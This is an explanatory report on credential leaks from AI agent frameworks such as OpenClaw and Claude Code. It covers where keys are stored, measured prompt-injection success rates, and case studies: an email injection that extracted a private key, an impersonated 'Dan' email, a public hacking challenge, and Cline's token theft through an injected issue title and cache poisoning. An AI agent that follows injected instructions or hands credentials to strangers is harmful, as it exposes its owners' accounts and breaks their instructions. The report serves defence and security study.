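# Leaked credentials from AI agent frameworks: how keys are taken and how often it is reported

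## How agent frameworks hold credentials and how outside text reaches them

An AI agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, files and accounts so that it can carry out tasks as well as write text. Examples include Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps such as Telegram. To act in someone's name, a framework needs credentials, which are secrets that grant access, such as a password, an access token, a private key or an API key (the string a program presents when it calls another company's service). During 2026, both researchers and thieves got credentials out of these systems, in some cases by writing text that the model read and acted on. Exfiltration means moving a secret out of the system that holds it to someone not entitled to it.

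Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement, in which the model emits a structured request, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. The framework holds the keys because it, rather than the model, runs the programs. It normally needs one key for the model service and one more for each mailbox, code host, database or cloud account the agent uses.

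### Where the credentials sit

Developers often keep credentials in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Many frameworks guide developers to store API keys there unencrypted, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field. The practice is older than agents and has a sound purpose, which is to keep keys out of the program's code. But a program started by the framework normally gets a copy of the same variables, so a script that the agent runs to test a web page may be able to read the key to the company's cloud account.

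Configuration files hold many of the remaining credentials. *MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious agent tools, notes that developers often put keys in a text file named .env. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in the program's data folder may contain secrets, including the main settings file, chat-app logins, token databases and saved conversations. NVIDIA's NemoClaw stores credentials as plain text and relies on file permissions to protect them, according to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026). Those permissions block the computer's other users, but an agent that runs under the owner's account can still read the files.

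Credential stores such as Apple's Keychain or the password manager 1Password encrypt secrets and release them when a program needs them. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026), which describes tests at the identity company Okta, rates these stores as much safer than a settings file. In one test, though, the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some Keychain items, and the agent fetched a Wi-Fi password and sent it over Telegram. OpenClaw lets owners replace keys in its settings with references to an outside store, but they must opt in for each key, and OpenClaw warns that the agent can still reach a plaintext copy left in a readable file. Docker's agent software never stores keys in its configuration files. It looks them up at run time and, according to Docker's *Managing Secrets*, checks environment variables first.

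Agent frameworks also write files of their own that can hold credentials. Memory files carry notes from one session to the next. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file at the start of each session, so a password in that portion reaches the model again in the next session. Claude Code also saves a transcript of each session as unencrypted text. Anthropic states that if a tool reads a .env file or a command prints a credential, the value goes into that transcript, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default.

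The last location is the context window, the text the model is currently reading. It holds the conversation so far, the files the agent has opened, the output of commands, the memory notes and the developer's standing instructions. The model needs a tool call to read a key in a settings file, but once a key is in the context window, the model can repeat it in anything it writes.

Agents inherit most of this access without anyone deliberately granting it. Security engineers call this *ambient authority*: a program gets the privileges of whatever started it, with no separate permission for each credential. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the term to skills, which are add-ons that combine written instructions with scripts. An installed skill gets the environment variables, settings files and network connection of the process that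 runs it. The agent as a whole inherits access in the same way. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Permission settings limit this access, and in current versions of Claude Code a classifier reviews most actions by default and blocks the ones it rates as risky.

### One harmless request, step by step

Suppose everyone involved is honest, and the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to find out why last night's backup failed, check whether the storage company has reported an outage, and email the answer to a colleague.

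1. The framework joins its standing instructions, the memory notes, a list of available tools and the owner's message into one text, and sends it to the model provider. The key for the model service travels alongside that text, so the model does not read it. A secret can enter the context here if the owner pasted one into the message or an earlier session left one in memory. The text also leaves the machine here, unless the model runs locally.
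2. The model replies with a request to read the backup log. Nothing has run yet.
3. The framework opens the log and collects its contents. If the backup script printed its storage password while failing, the password is now part of the result. (Chen and colleagues found this kind of careless printing to be the main way skills expose credentials.)
4. The framework sends the model a new message containing everything so far plus the log. The password leaves the machine, and it does so again on every later round, because each request repeats the conversation.
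5. The model requests the storage company's status page, and the framework fetches it. This is the first text in the exchange that a stranger wrote. The fetch is also a way out, since a web address can carry data to the server that receives it.
6. The model requests an email to the colleague. The framework attaches the mailbox token itself, so that token need not enter the context, but whatever the model put in the body of the email goes out.
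7. The model writes its final answer and requests no more tools, which ends the loop. If the answer appears in a chat app, the chat company gets a copy. If it contains a link to an image, displaying the image sends a request to another server.

Steps 1 and 4 send text to the model provider in every task, so they are easy to overlook. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing fake credentials and web addresses that raise an alarm when someone tries them. Third parties opened the addresses and used the credentials, according to a newsletter's summary of the study, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos reported evidence of break-ins at providers and evidence that marketplaces reselling access to models were reading customers' prompts.

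An agent can also leak secrets without an outsider's involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the computer's environment variables instead, and leaked live passwords. Kirk and Daly told an agent to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business, and it put every credential it had into the email field. The agent ran on a small model that its makers had deliberately left without safety training, so the result is weak evidence about the leading commercial models.

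### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Step 5 matters most for theft. The model should treat a status page as data to read and report on. But if the page contains a sentence addressed to AI agents, nothing in the system forces the model to treat that sentence differently from the owner's message. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparing it with an old attack on databases, in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers solved that problem because a database can be built to keep commands and data apart. A language model has no separate channel for commands, since it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

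Developers try to separate text from different sources with hidden labels, which mark each stretch as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to rank these sources. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish text by these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognize the label from the model's internal activity. Only the labels differed, so the classifier could learn nothing else. They then ran the classifier on a real conversation. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when correctly labeled, 83% with no labels, and 85% when they labeled the whole conversation as user text. In three of the models, the classifier rated user-style text labeled as tool output 79% to 88% likely to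 be user text.

The model seems to infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, which an attacker can control. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. This is good evidence for the mechanism but a poor guide to how often current products fail, because the attempts were experimental and the detailed case study used a small open-weight model.

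Measured success rates are lower, and falling. In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts on newer Claude models in Claude Code, and none succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison, who helped to coin the term prompt injection, welcomed that result but still wanted independent confirmation. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he gives the example of a software package whose ordinary-looking setup notes send the agent to a second, malicious package. His doubt seems fair, because a true success rate of 0.4% could have produced no successes even in 720 independent attempts, and these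 attempts drew on only 72 scenarios.

### Hidden instructions and direct requests

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent and can leave the text anywhere the agent will find it, such as in an email, a web page, a document or the title of a bug report. The attacker doesn't have to be a criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud division was sending AI agents prompts that sought local data, as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company says it will stop.

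In a *direct request*, someone who can already talk to the agent asks it for the secret. The attacker is speaking as a user, so there is no need for hidden content that the agent will mistake for the user's words. OpenClaw warns that when a whole workplace shares one agent, any permitted sender could use its tools to get at the credentials it holds. Kirk and Daly tested what an attacker could do after taking over the owner's Telegram account. The agent displayed a token in a window on the owner's computer. After a restart cleared that exchange from its context, it took a screenshot of the desktop on request and posted it, with the token visible, in the Telegram chat. In a separate test, they asked for the token to a test Gmail account. The agent supplied it, then warned that exposing it in Telegram was a security risk and that the user should revoke it.

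Direct requests and hidden instructions call for different defenses. Restricting who may message the agent helps against direct requests. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels by default answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. This restriction does little against hidden instructions because, according to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, the agent still reads other people's emails and web pages even when the owner is the only permitted sender.

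### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The backup request above meets all three. The log is private, a stranger wrote the status page, and both the fetch and the email can send data off the machine. Willison argues that users create this combination without noticing as they add convenient tools, and that no vendor can check every combination of tools. Sometimes a single tool meets all three conditions. GitHub's official connector for agents, for example, could read public bug reports, read private code and publish changes.

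Removing any one condition prevents the attack, and Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting from 2026, limits outgoing network requests. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answer, but there are fewer ways for data to leave. Such limits are harder to apply to an agent that sends email or publishes code, because it needs outgoing access to do its job.

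### A stolen key and misused access

Willison's conditions cover all private data, but credentials are a special case because a thief who has one no longer needs the agent. A long-lived token works from any computer until it expires or its owner revokes it, and owners are slow to do so. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells software for finding leaked secrets, reports that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The remedy is rotation, which means replacing the credential with a new one and revoking the old one.

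An attacker can also misuse the agent's access without taking the key. In July 2026, researchers at Noma Labs put instructions for an agent in a bug report on a public GitHub project. The agent could also read the same organization's private projects, and it posted a file from one of them as a public comment. Giving the agent less access would have helped, but rotating credentials would not, because none were taken. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), who test their own company's credential vault in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, acknowledge that although keeping keys out of the model's context closes several leaks, an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive action it has permission for.

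### Thefts, demonstrations and exposures

Reports of "leaked agent credentials" mix three kinds of event. In a *confirmed theft*, an outsider obtained a working credential without permission, and the victim or forensic evidence has confirmed it. In a *demonstration*, a researcher extracted a credential from a test system or with permission, as Kirk and Daly did. An *exposure* is a credential that outsiders could reach, whether or not anyone is known to have taken it. GitGuardian counted exposures when it found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents. It could verify only 2,117 as valid.

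These figures cannot be combined into one total because they measure different things. The exposure count is a number of character strings, many of which may no longer work and may never have been copied. The number of demonstrations depends on how much effort researchers put in, since they can run any number of them on one flaw. Confirmed thefts are the events that matter, but the count includes only those that somebody noticed and reported. A single incident can also be hard to classify. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, announced that it had detected unauthorized access to its customers' stored secrets and advised them to rotate their keys. Kenney and colleagues note that the announcement does not establish that every secret was taken or abused. For any one customer, the incident therefore counts as an exposure, and as a confirmed theft only if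 there is evidence that the intruder took that customer's key.

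## A private key taken by email in five minutes, and later tests of OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, a software engineer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that he renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, at the request of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. It became OpenClaw soon afterwards. Its central program, the gateway, connects the chat apps, the model and the tools. The owner chooses the model, which may be a leading commercial one or a small free one, and different models can respond very differently to the same email.

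### Kukuy's demonstration

On January 27, a few days after the AI assistant Clawdbot went viral, Matvey Kukuy posted a screenshot on X. According to his caption, he sent Clawdbot an email containing a prompt injection, asked it to check its email, and received a private key from the machine it ran on. He wrote that this "took 5 minutes." ForkLog's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Clawdbot AI Agent for Cryptocurrency Theft* (2026) reproduces the post and identifies the key as an OpenSSH private key, which lets its holder log in to any server that accepts it.

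Kukuy did not publish the steps by which the email exposed the key. Presumably the model read the email, requested the key file and then requested an outgoing email containing the key. This was a demonstration, since Kukuy both wrote the malicious email and instructed the agent. Nobody has reported an outside victim.

The evidence is limited. Kukuy published no log and did not name the model, describe the agent's settings, or say how many injections he tried before one worked. The five minutes could include writing the injection, or cover only the time from sending the email to receiving the key. In his own company's account, *How to Run OpenClaw Securely*, Orlando (2026) writes that Kukuy "waited for the agent to check its inbox", but Kukuy wrote that he asked it to. The attack needed one ordinary request from the owner if Kukuy had to ask, and no action from the owner if the agent checked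 its mail on a schedule.

Kukuy also had a commercial interest in the demonstration. He runs Archestra, which he founded in London in 2025 with Joey Orlando and Ildar Iskhakov. According to AI World (2026), its platform places fixed rules between language models and company data, and these apply regardless of the model's output. Kukuy's post ended by recommending Archestra, and Orlando's article goes from the demonstration to installation instructions. This does not make the result false, but a company promoting its product has good reason to publish the attempt that worked and leave out any that failed.

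### Two similar tests with more detail

Luca Beurer-Kellner, a research engineer at the security company Snyk, got a similar result at about the same time. He emailed his own agent from an unfamiliar address, posed as himself, and asked for OpenClaw's main settings file. Besides any API keys, that file holds the gateway's token, which gives administrator control of the agent to anyone who can reach the gateway over the internet. Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* (2026) reports that the agent complied, but Beurer-Kellner had tuned it for "high eagerness", and it asked for his approval before replying. OpenClaw requires this approval by default, although Snyk had seen many owners set up their agents to answer email without it. Unless Kukuy had changed that default, he too would have had to approve the reply that contained his key.

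A journalist's experiment a week later makes the five-minute theft easy to believe. For Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), he installed OpenClaw on a small spare computer, gave it a throwaway Gmail account and some fake files, and scheduled it to summarize unread email every five minutes. He then emailed it from an unfamiliar address to ask for bank details. About a minute later the agent replied with a fake bank statement attached, though he had not told it which file to pick or how to send a reply.

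That agent ran on a version of Qwen3 small enough for a home gaming PC. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sent the bank details just as readily. GPT-5 nano read the financial documents but asked for confirmation before sending anything, which stopped the attack because the attacker could not answer on the owner's behalf. Two of Google's cheaper Gemini models searched for the documents but hit a usage limit before sending them. The files were bank statements, but an agent that will find and email those could do the same with a key file.

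### An email from "Dan"

The data-security company Varonis published a fuller set of tests, *Phishing for Lobsters*, in June 2026. Its researchers connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox and filled it with invented business mail, including mock keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. They ran four scenarios under two sets of instructions. One set covered only productivity, and the other also warned about phishing and told the agent to verify senders before acting. They tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

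In one scenario, someone emailed from an outside Gmail address, claiming to be Dan, the team lead, and to need access to a test system during an emergency. The agent searched the mailbox, found AWS keys, database logins and SSH credentials, and sent them to the stranger in plain text. It did this even under the stricter instructions, and acknowledged afterwards in its reasoning that it had broken them. Under both sets of instructions, the agent also complied with a more casual request for the week's customer list, sending out records of 247 fictitious companies.

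The agent did better against more technical attacks. When a fake timesheet application asked for access to the Google account, the agent checked where the login would lead, judged the site suspicious and stopped. When an email offered a gift card, the agent with basic instructions opened the phishing page and entered made-up details, while the agent with stricter instructions refused to open it. GPT-5.4 was more reluctant than Gemini to enter data on outside sites without confirmation, but both models were fooled by the messages from supposed colleagues.

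Dan's email made a plausible request that its sender had no right to make, and it contained no hidden instructions. It was therefore closer to a direct request than to an indirect prompt injection, although it arrived through the mailbox. Filters that look for disguised commands would find little in it.

Varonis did not publish the number of runs, so success rates cannot be calculated from its results. It found that the stricter instructions "measurably reduced compromise rates" but did not give the rates. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) does give counts. None of 14 attempts to get at credentials succeeded against OpenClaw on GPT-5.4 mini, a close relative of one of the models Varonis tested, and neither did any of 15 attempts at exfiltration. On Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, 3 of the 15 exfiltration attempts worked. The GPT-5.4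 mini results may differ from Varonis's because cases in a security test suite tend to look more like attacks than Dan's email, which looked like work, or because 14 attempts are very few.

### False pretexts at Okta and LayerX

Kirk and Daly's tests at Okta also used OpenClaw, with models of very different quality. The pie shop's form was filled in by dolphin-mistral:7b, a model without safety training. Its standing instructions mentioned a tool for managing credentials, but nobody had told it to reveal credentials.

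The agents that revealed a Wi-Fi password and a screenshot of a token ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which have safety training. For the Wi-Fi password, Kirk and Daly told the agent to act as an IT helpdesk administrator. For the token, they asked the agent to retrieve it but keep it out of Telegram, saying that showing it there would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and displayed the token on the desktop instead. Claude refused some other requests. In one exchange, the agent acknowledged having live credentials in its context and declined to provide code that would expose them. Kirk and Daly describe selected exchanges and give no success rates, so their tests show that a well-trained model can leak a token to someone who has taken over the owner's chat account, but not how often it would.

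The security company LayerX used a game as a pretext in its tests of five AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. It did not test OpenClaw, but these products also act with the user's own logins. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked each agent to win. Once the agent had worked out this rule, the last step sent it to an address that redirected to the user's work account on GitHub. All six products copied SSH login details from a test file there and handed them over to finish the game.

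LayerX published these results in June 2026, but they are for older versions, since it had reported the flaw to five of the vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report, and the other three vendors never replied.

### A public challenge that nobody won

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval, who used OpenClaw for personal tasks, gave an OpenClaw agent an email address and a file of secrets, and invited the public to steal the secrets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model.

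Under the rules on the challenge's website, HackMyClaw (2026), entrants could attack only by email, and the first to obtain the file would win a prize that eventually reached $1,000. The agent had about 15 lines of instructions never to reveal the file, and not to run commands, change its own settings or send data out because of anything in an email. It could send email, and the only safeguard against doing so without its owner's approval was an instruction. An entrant who persuaded the agent to ignore that instruction would have received the secrets in a reply.

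Irarrázaval recounts in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) that 1,600 senders sent 4,000 emails within three days. They posed as OpenClaw's administrators, as auditors with a deadline and as the agent's own future self, and several switched to French, Spanish or Italian. Crude commands to ignore the instructions failed at once. Fake support tickets and impersonated authorities "got closer", in his judgment, but by the end about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and none had obtained the secret. Running the model cost $500, and Google suspended the agent's account because of the volume of mail.

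In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) found the result surprising but consistent with his own observation that the labs' training had made these attacks much harder. He still would not recommend a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

Irarrázaval's evidence is far better than Kukuy's screenshot because he named the model, published the instructions, counted the failures and offered strangers money to prove him wrong.

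### What zero successes in 6,000 attempts can establish

A run of failed attempts limits how high the success rate is likely to be, but doesn't prove that it is zero. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. When *n* is large, that value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 6,000 attempts, the bound is 3/6,000, or 0.05% per attempt. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of at least one leak would have been more than 95%.

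That rate is low, but at the upper bound, a mailbox receiving 100 such emails a day could still leak about once every 20 days. By the same method, the success rate on GPT-5.4 mini could be as high as 19%, given the 14 failed attempts.

However, the attempts in the challenge were not independent. A commenter in hentrep's *HackMyClaw* (2026), a Hacker News thread, pointed out that the agent found many attacks each time it checked its mail, so the clumsy ones alerted it to the subtle ones. Irarrázaval agreed that this affected the exercise. Around the 500th email, the agent also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". After a few hundred attacks, it began to skip emails as probable injections, until Irarrázaval restarted it. Some of the 6,000 emails therefore hardly tested the model. Many also came from the same people, one of whom sent 20 variations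 in four minutes.

The bound changes a great deal with what counts as one trial:

| One trial is | Trials without a leak | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| an email | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| a participant | about 2,000 | 0.15% |
| an hourly check of the mailbox in the first three days | at most 72 | 4% or more |
| an email from an expert, if 1% of emails were | 60 | 5% |

The hourly figure assumes that the emails in each check either all succeeded or all failed, which is surely too pessimistic. (The agent checked its mail hourly at first and every three hours later.) The true bound for emails like these is probably between 0.05% and 4%, and Irarrázaval's data cannot narrow that range. He considered testing each email on a fresh copy of the agent, which would have solved the problem but cost more.

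As the last row of the table shows, even if the attempts were independent, the bound would apply only to attacks like the ones people tried, in the same proportions. Most were single emails. A failed attempt got no reply, so entrants couldn't learn what had nearly worked. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once.

Hidden instructions can also work in one kind of content when they fail in a more familiar one. The Hacker News reported in June 2026 that the security company Imperva had hidden instructions in the name field of a shared WhatsApp contact, and that OpenClaw, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, downloaded and ran the researchers' script. Instructions hidden in an ordinary image failed in the same tests, probably because models have been trained on many examples of that trick. OpenClaw had labeled text from web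 pages as untrusted but not contact names, and it has since fixed this.

The agent was also unusually easy to defend, because its job was to read and summarize emails and it had no customers to serve. Irarrázaval suggested that agents should perhaps treat every incoming email as an attack. Commenters replied that such an agent would be useless for legitimate mail. This is a strong objection, because Dan's email worked by resembling the requests an office assistant is meant to handle.

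### Model, instructions, effort and permissions

Kukuy's five minutes and Irarrázaval's 6,000 failures are both believable, because the two agents probably had little in common beyond the software.

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model, even within the same framework. In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), instructions planted in the documentation of an OpenClaw add-on succeeded 75% of the time on Claude Sonnet, 40% on Gemini, 35% on GPT-5.4 and 3.3% on Claude Opus. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) reports that only Claude and Qwen consistently resisted its test of indirect prompt injection. But a model's brand doesn't reliably predict its resistance, since a small Qwen model mailed out the journalist's bank statement. Newer models do better. Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based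 prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

It is harder to tell how much the owner's instructions add. Irarrázaval credits both the model and his 15 lines of instructions, but nobody ran the challenge without those lines. Varonis's stricter instructions stopped the gift-card scam but did nothing against Dan. One participant in hentrep's thread had told an OpenClaw agent on Kimi K2.5 never to divulge secrets and to take commands only from its owner. Friends who chatted with it over WhatsApp got secrets anyway, sometimes without asking, because the agent confused them with the owner. Such instructions seem to work about as well as the model can apply them under pressure.

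Attackers who can persist and see results do much better than Irarrázaval's entrants. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, the same model, against repeated attacks. In a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had broken through in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat. (If those attempts had been independent, 200 of them would have made success practically certain. Some targets evidently resist every variation, while others give way quickly.)

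Attackers had further advantages in the public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They saw the agent's conversation before writing, knew exactly which action to aim for and saw results as they came in. Against Opus 4.5, they succeeded in about 0.5% of 12,000 attempts, ten times the simple bound from Irarrázaval's challenge, and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The models and goals differed, so the factor of ten is only a rough guide to how much feedback helps. Skill also mattered, as a few participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and four of the five attack templates that worked across many scenarios each came from a single person.

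Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage whatever the model does. Orlando recommends running OpenClaw in a container, an isolated environment with access only to the folders the owner shares. An agent confined this way could not have read the key file that Kukuy received, however persuasive his email was. A container would not have stopped Dan, because those credentials were in the mailbox the agent had to read. For that case, Varonis recommends blocking email to addresses the agent has never written to, or having a person approve the first message. Approval works only if that person reads the request carefully, and Beurer-Kellner's agent did ask for his approval before it answered.

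## The Cline publishing token, stolen through an issue title

Cline is an open-source coding assistant, available as an extension for code editors and as a command-line program that developers install from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of the command-line program on npm. Cline has confirmed the theft, and the evidence traces it to a GitHub issue whose title contained instructions for an AI agent. Of the thefts that began with injected text, this one has the fullest public record.

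The agent in Cline's repository had no access to the publishing token, unlike the agent in the OpenClaw email tests, which could read the secrets it gave away. The attacker reached the token through a second automated job, which did not use AI.

### An agent that sorted incoming issues

On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added an automated workflow to handle new GitHub issues, which are bug reports or requests that anyone with an account can post on a public project. An automated workflow is a job that a code-hosting service runs when an event occurs, often with access to the project's secrets. Whenever someone opened an issue, Cline's workflow started Claude Code on a temporary machine with instructions to investigate and reply.

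Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) identifies two settings that made this dangerous. One let any GitHub user trigger the job, and the other gave Claude a shell, so it could run any command on the temporary machine. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that the combination was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

The workflow also pasted the issue's title, written by a stranger, directly into the message that contained Cline's instructions to Claude. Only the word "Title" separated it from those instructions, whereas a fetched web page would have been labeled as tool output.

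Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and tested it on a copy of the repository with his own API key. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) reports that Claude ran his code in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which had resisted nearly every attack in the public competition described earlier. The placement of the issue title probably explains part of the difference. Khan also used a good pretext. He told the agent to install a helper program before continuing, a step many software projects require.

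### From the title to the token

Khan and Cline describe the same route, which passes through five components:

1. **The issue title.** GitHub starts the sorting job and inserts the title into Claude's instructions. The title tells Claude to install a software package.
2. **The agent.** Claude requests the installation. The package's address seems to belong to Cline's repository, but the code is in the attacker's own copy of it, because GitHub makes changes in a copy reachable through the original project's address.
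3. **The attacker's code.** A package can include a script that runs during installation. The attacker's script therefore runs before Claude has any chance to read it, and the attacker now controls the temporary machine.
4. **The shared build cache.** The cache is a store of files that jobs save so that later jobs need not download them again. The attacker's code replaces some of those files with altered ones.
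5. **The nightly release job.** At about 2 a.m. UTC, a separate job builds and publishes a test version of Cline. It loads the altered files from the cache and runs them. This job holds the publishing tokens, so the attacker's code can read them and send them out.

The sorting job could read the repository and write on issues but not change any code, and the only valuable secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's service. Those limits did not cover the cache. GitHub lets every job on a project's main branch read and write the same cache, even jobs that nobody set up to use it. The release job ran code from the cache without checking who had put it there. Anyone who took over the sorting job could therefore run code of their choice in the release job, the most powerful one on the branch.

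This technique is called *cache poisoning*. GitHub guards against it by preventing jobs from overwriting saved entries and by requiring a permission to delete them, which the sorting job lacked. But once a project's cache passes 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries. An attacker can add junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, then save altered files under the same names. GitHub used to clear the excess once every 24 hours. On November 20, 2025, a month before Cline added its agent, GitHub began clearing it immediately, which let an attacker do the replacement in minutes from a single job. Khan had already published a tool that automates the process.

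Cache poisoning doesn't require an AI agent. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes how Khan used it against the web framework Angular, starting from an ordinary script injection in a job with few privileges and ending with an access token for the project's robot account. In Cline's case, the agent made it unusually easy to get in, because an outsider could get code to run by writing a persuasive sentence.

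The case also shows a gap in how people review agents. Someone applying Willison's three conditions to the sorting job would have listed the Anthropic key among the private data it could read, but not the publishing tokens, because they belonged to another job.

Cline used separate jobs for its nightly test versions and its full releases, but a token from the nightly job could publish either. The two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie a token to a publisher, and npm ties it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and npm package for both kinds of release. It later told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each production release, which had "helped reduce exposure." But that approval was a step in Cline's own workflow, and a thief with the token could skip the workflow and publish from any computer.

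### Unanswered reports and the attacker's issue

Khan reported the flaw on January 1 through GitHub's private reporting channel and emailed Cline's security address the same day. Nobody replied. He emailed a Cline developer on January 8 and sent the chief executive a direct message on January 18. He sent a last email on February 7 and received only a ticket number.

By then someone else had used the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the security researcher Michael Bargury (2026) reconstructs the attack from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity that preserves events after users delete the originals. An account named glthub-actions, spelled with a lowercase L to resemble GitHub's own name, copied Cline's repository at 03:39 UTC on January 28. At 03:51 it opened issue 8904, with a title that contained an instruction for the agent to install a package from that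 copy. About five minutes later it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error", which would have hidden the attack from anyone glancing through Cline's issues. It opened and closed further test issues until January 31.

Bargury dates the theft of the credentials to the minute the issue opened, which is too early if the attacker used the cache, because the tokens were available only inside the release jobs. If the nightly job ran on schedule, it started about two hours before the issue opened, and the next chance to steal the tokens came about 22 hours after the issue opened.

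Khan's observations suggest an even later date. While checking Cline's jobs for signs of an attack, he found that several nightly runs between January 31 and February 3 had failed in an unusual way, with a cleanup step stopping without producing any output. This happens when the files altered by his own tool malfunction. The npm publishing job had failed in the same way. Khan concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, possibly with his tool. He thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in but could not confirm it.

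On February 9, Khan published his findings, 39 days after his first report. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes, so the delay evidently came from nobody acting on his messages rather than from technical difficulty. Cline later told him that its response to the original report had been "unacceptable."

Khan's article is unlikely to have helped the attacker, though it described the flaw before Cline had fixed it and Bargury at first wondered whether it had played a part. The attacker opened issue 8904 twelve days before the article appeared, and anyone who learned of the flaw from the article had only half an hour before Cline removed the agent.

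### The token Cline failed to revoke

Removing the workflows prevented further theft by this route but did not disable any token already taken. Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension stores. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It then checked npm's page for managing the organization's tokens, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked.

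The next day, February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and Khan passed the message on to Cline. Cline answered on February 11 that it had revoked every earlier token. It had also audited its releases since December 21, found no unauthorized ones, and said users did not need to do anything.

The anonymous sender was right about npm. No evidence supports the claim about OpenVSX, and Cline maintains that it rotated that token properly on February 9. Trying the old npm token would have exposed the mistake at once. Cline now requires staff to test the revoked credential instead of relying on a dashboard. In its post-mortem, Cline admitted the failed rotation but did not mention the warning. It was more candid in a message to Khan on February 17: "You were right, and we should have investigated that more carefully."

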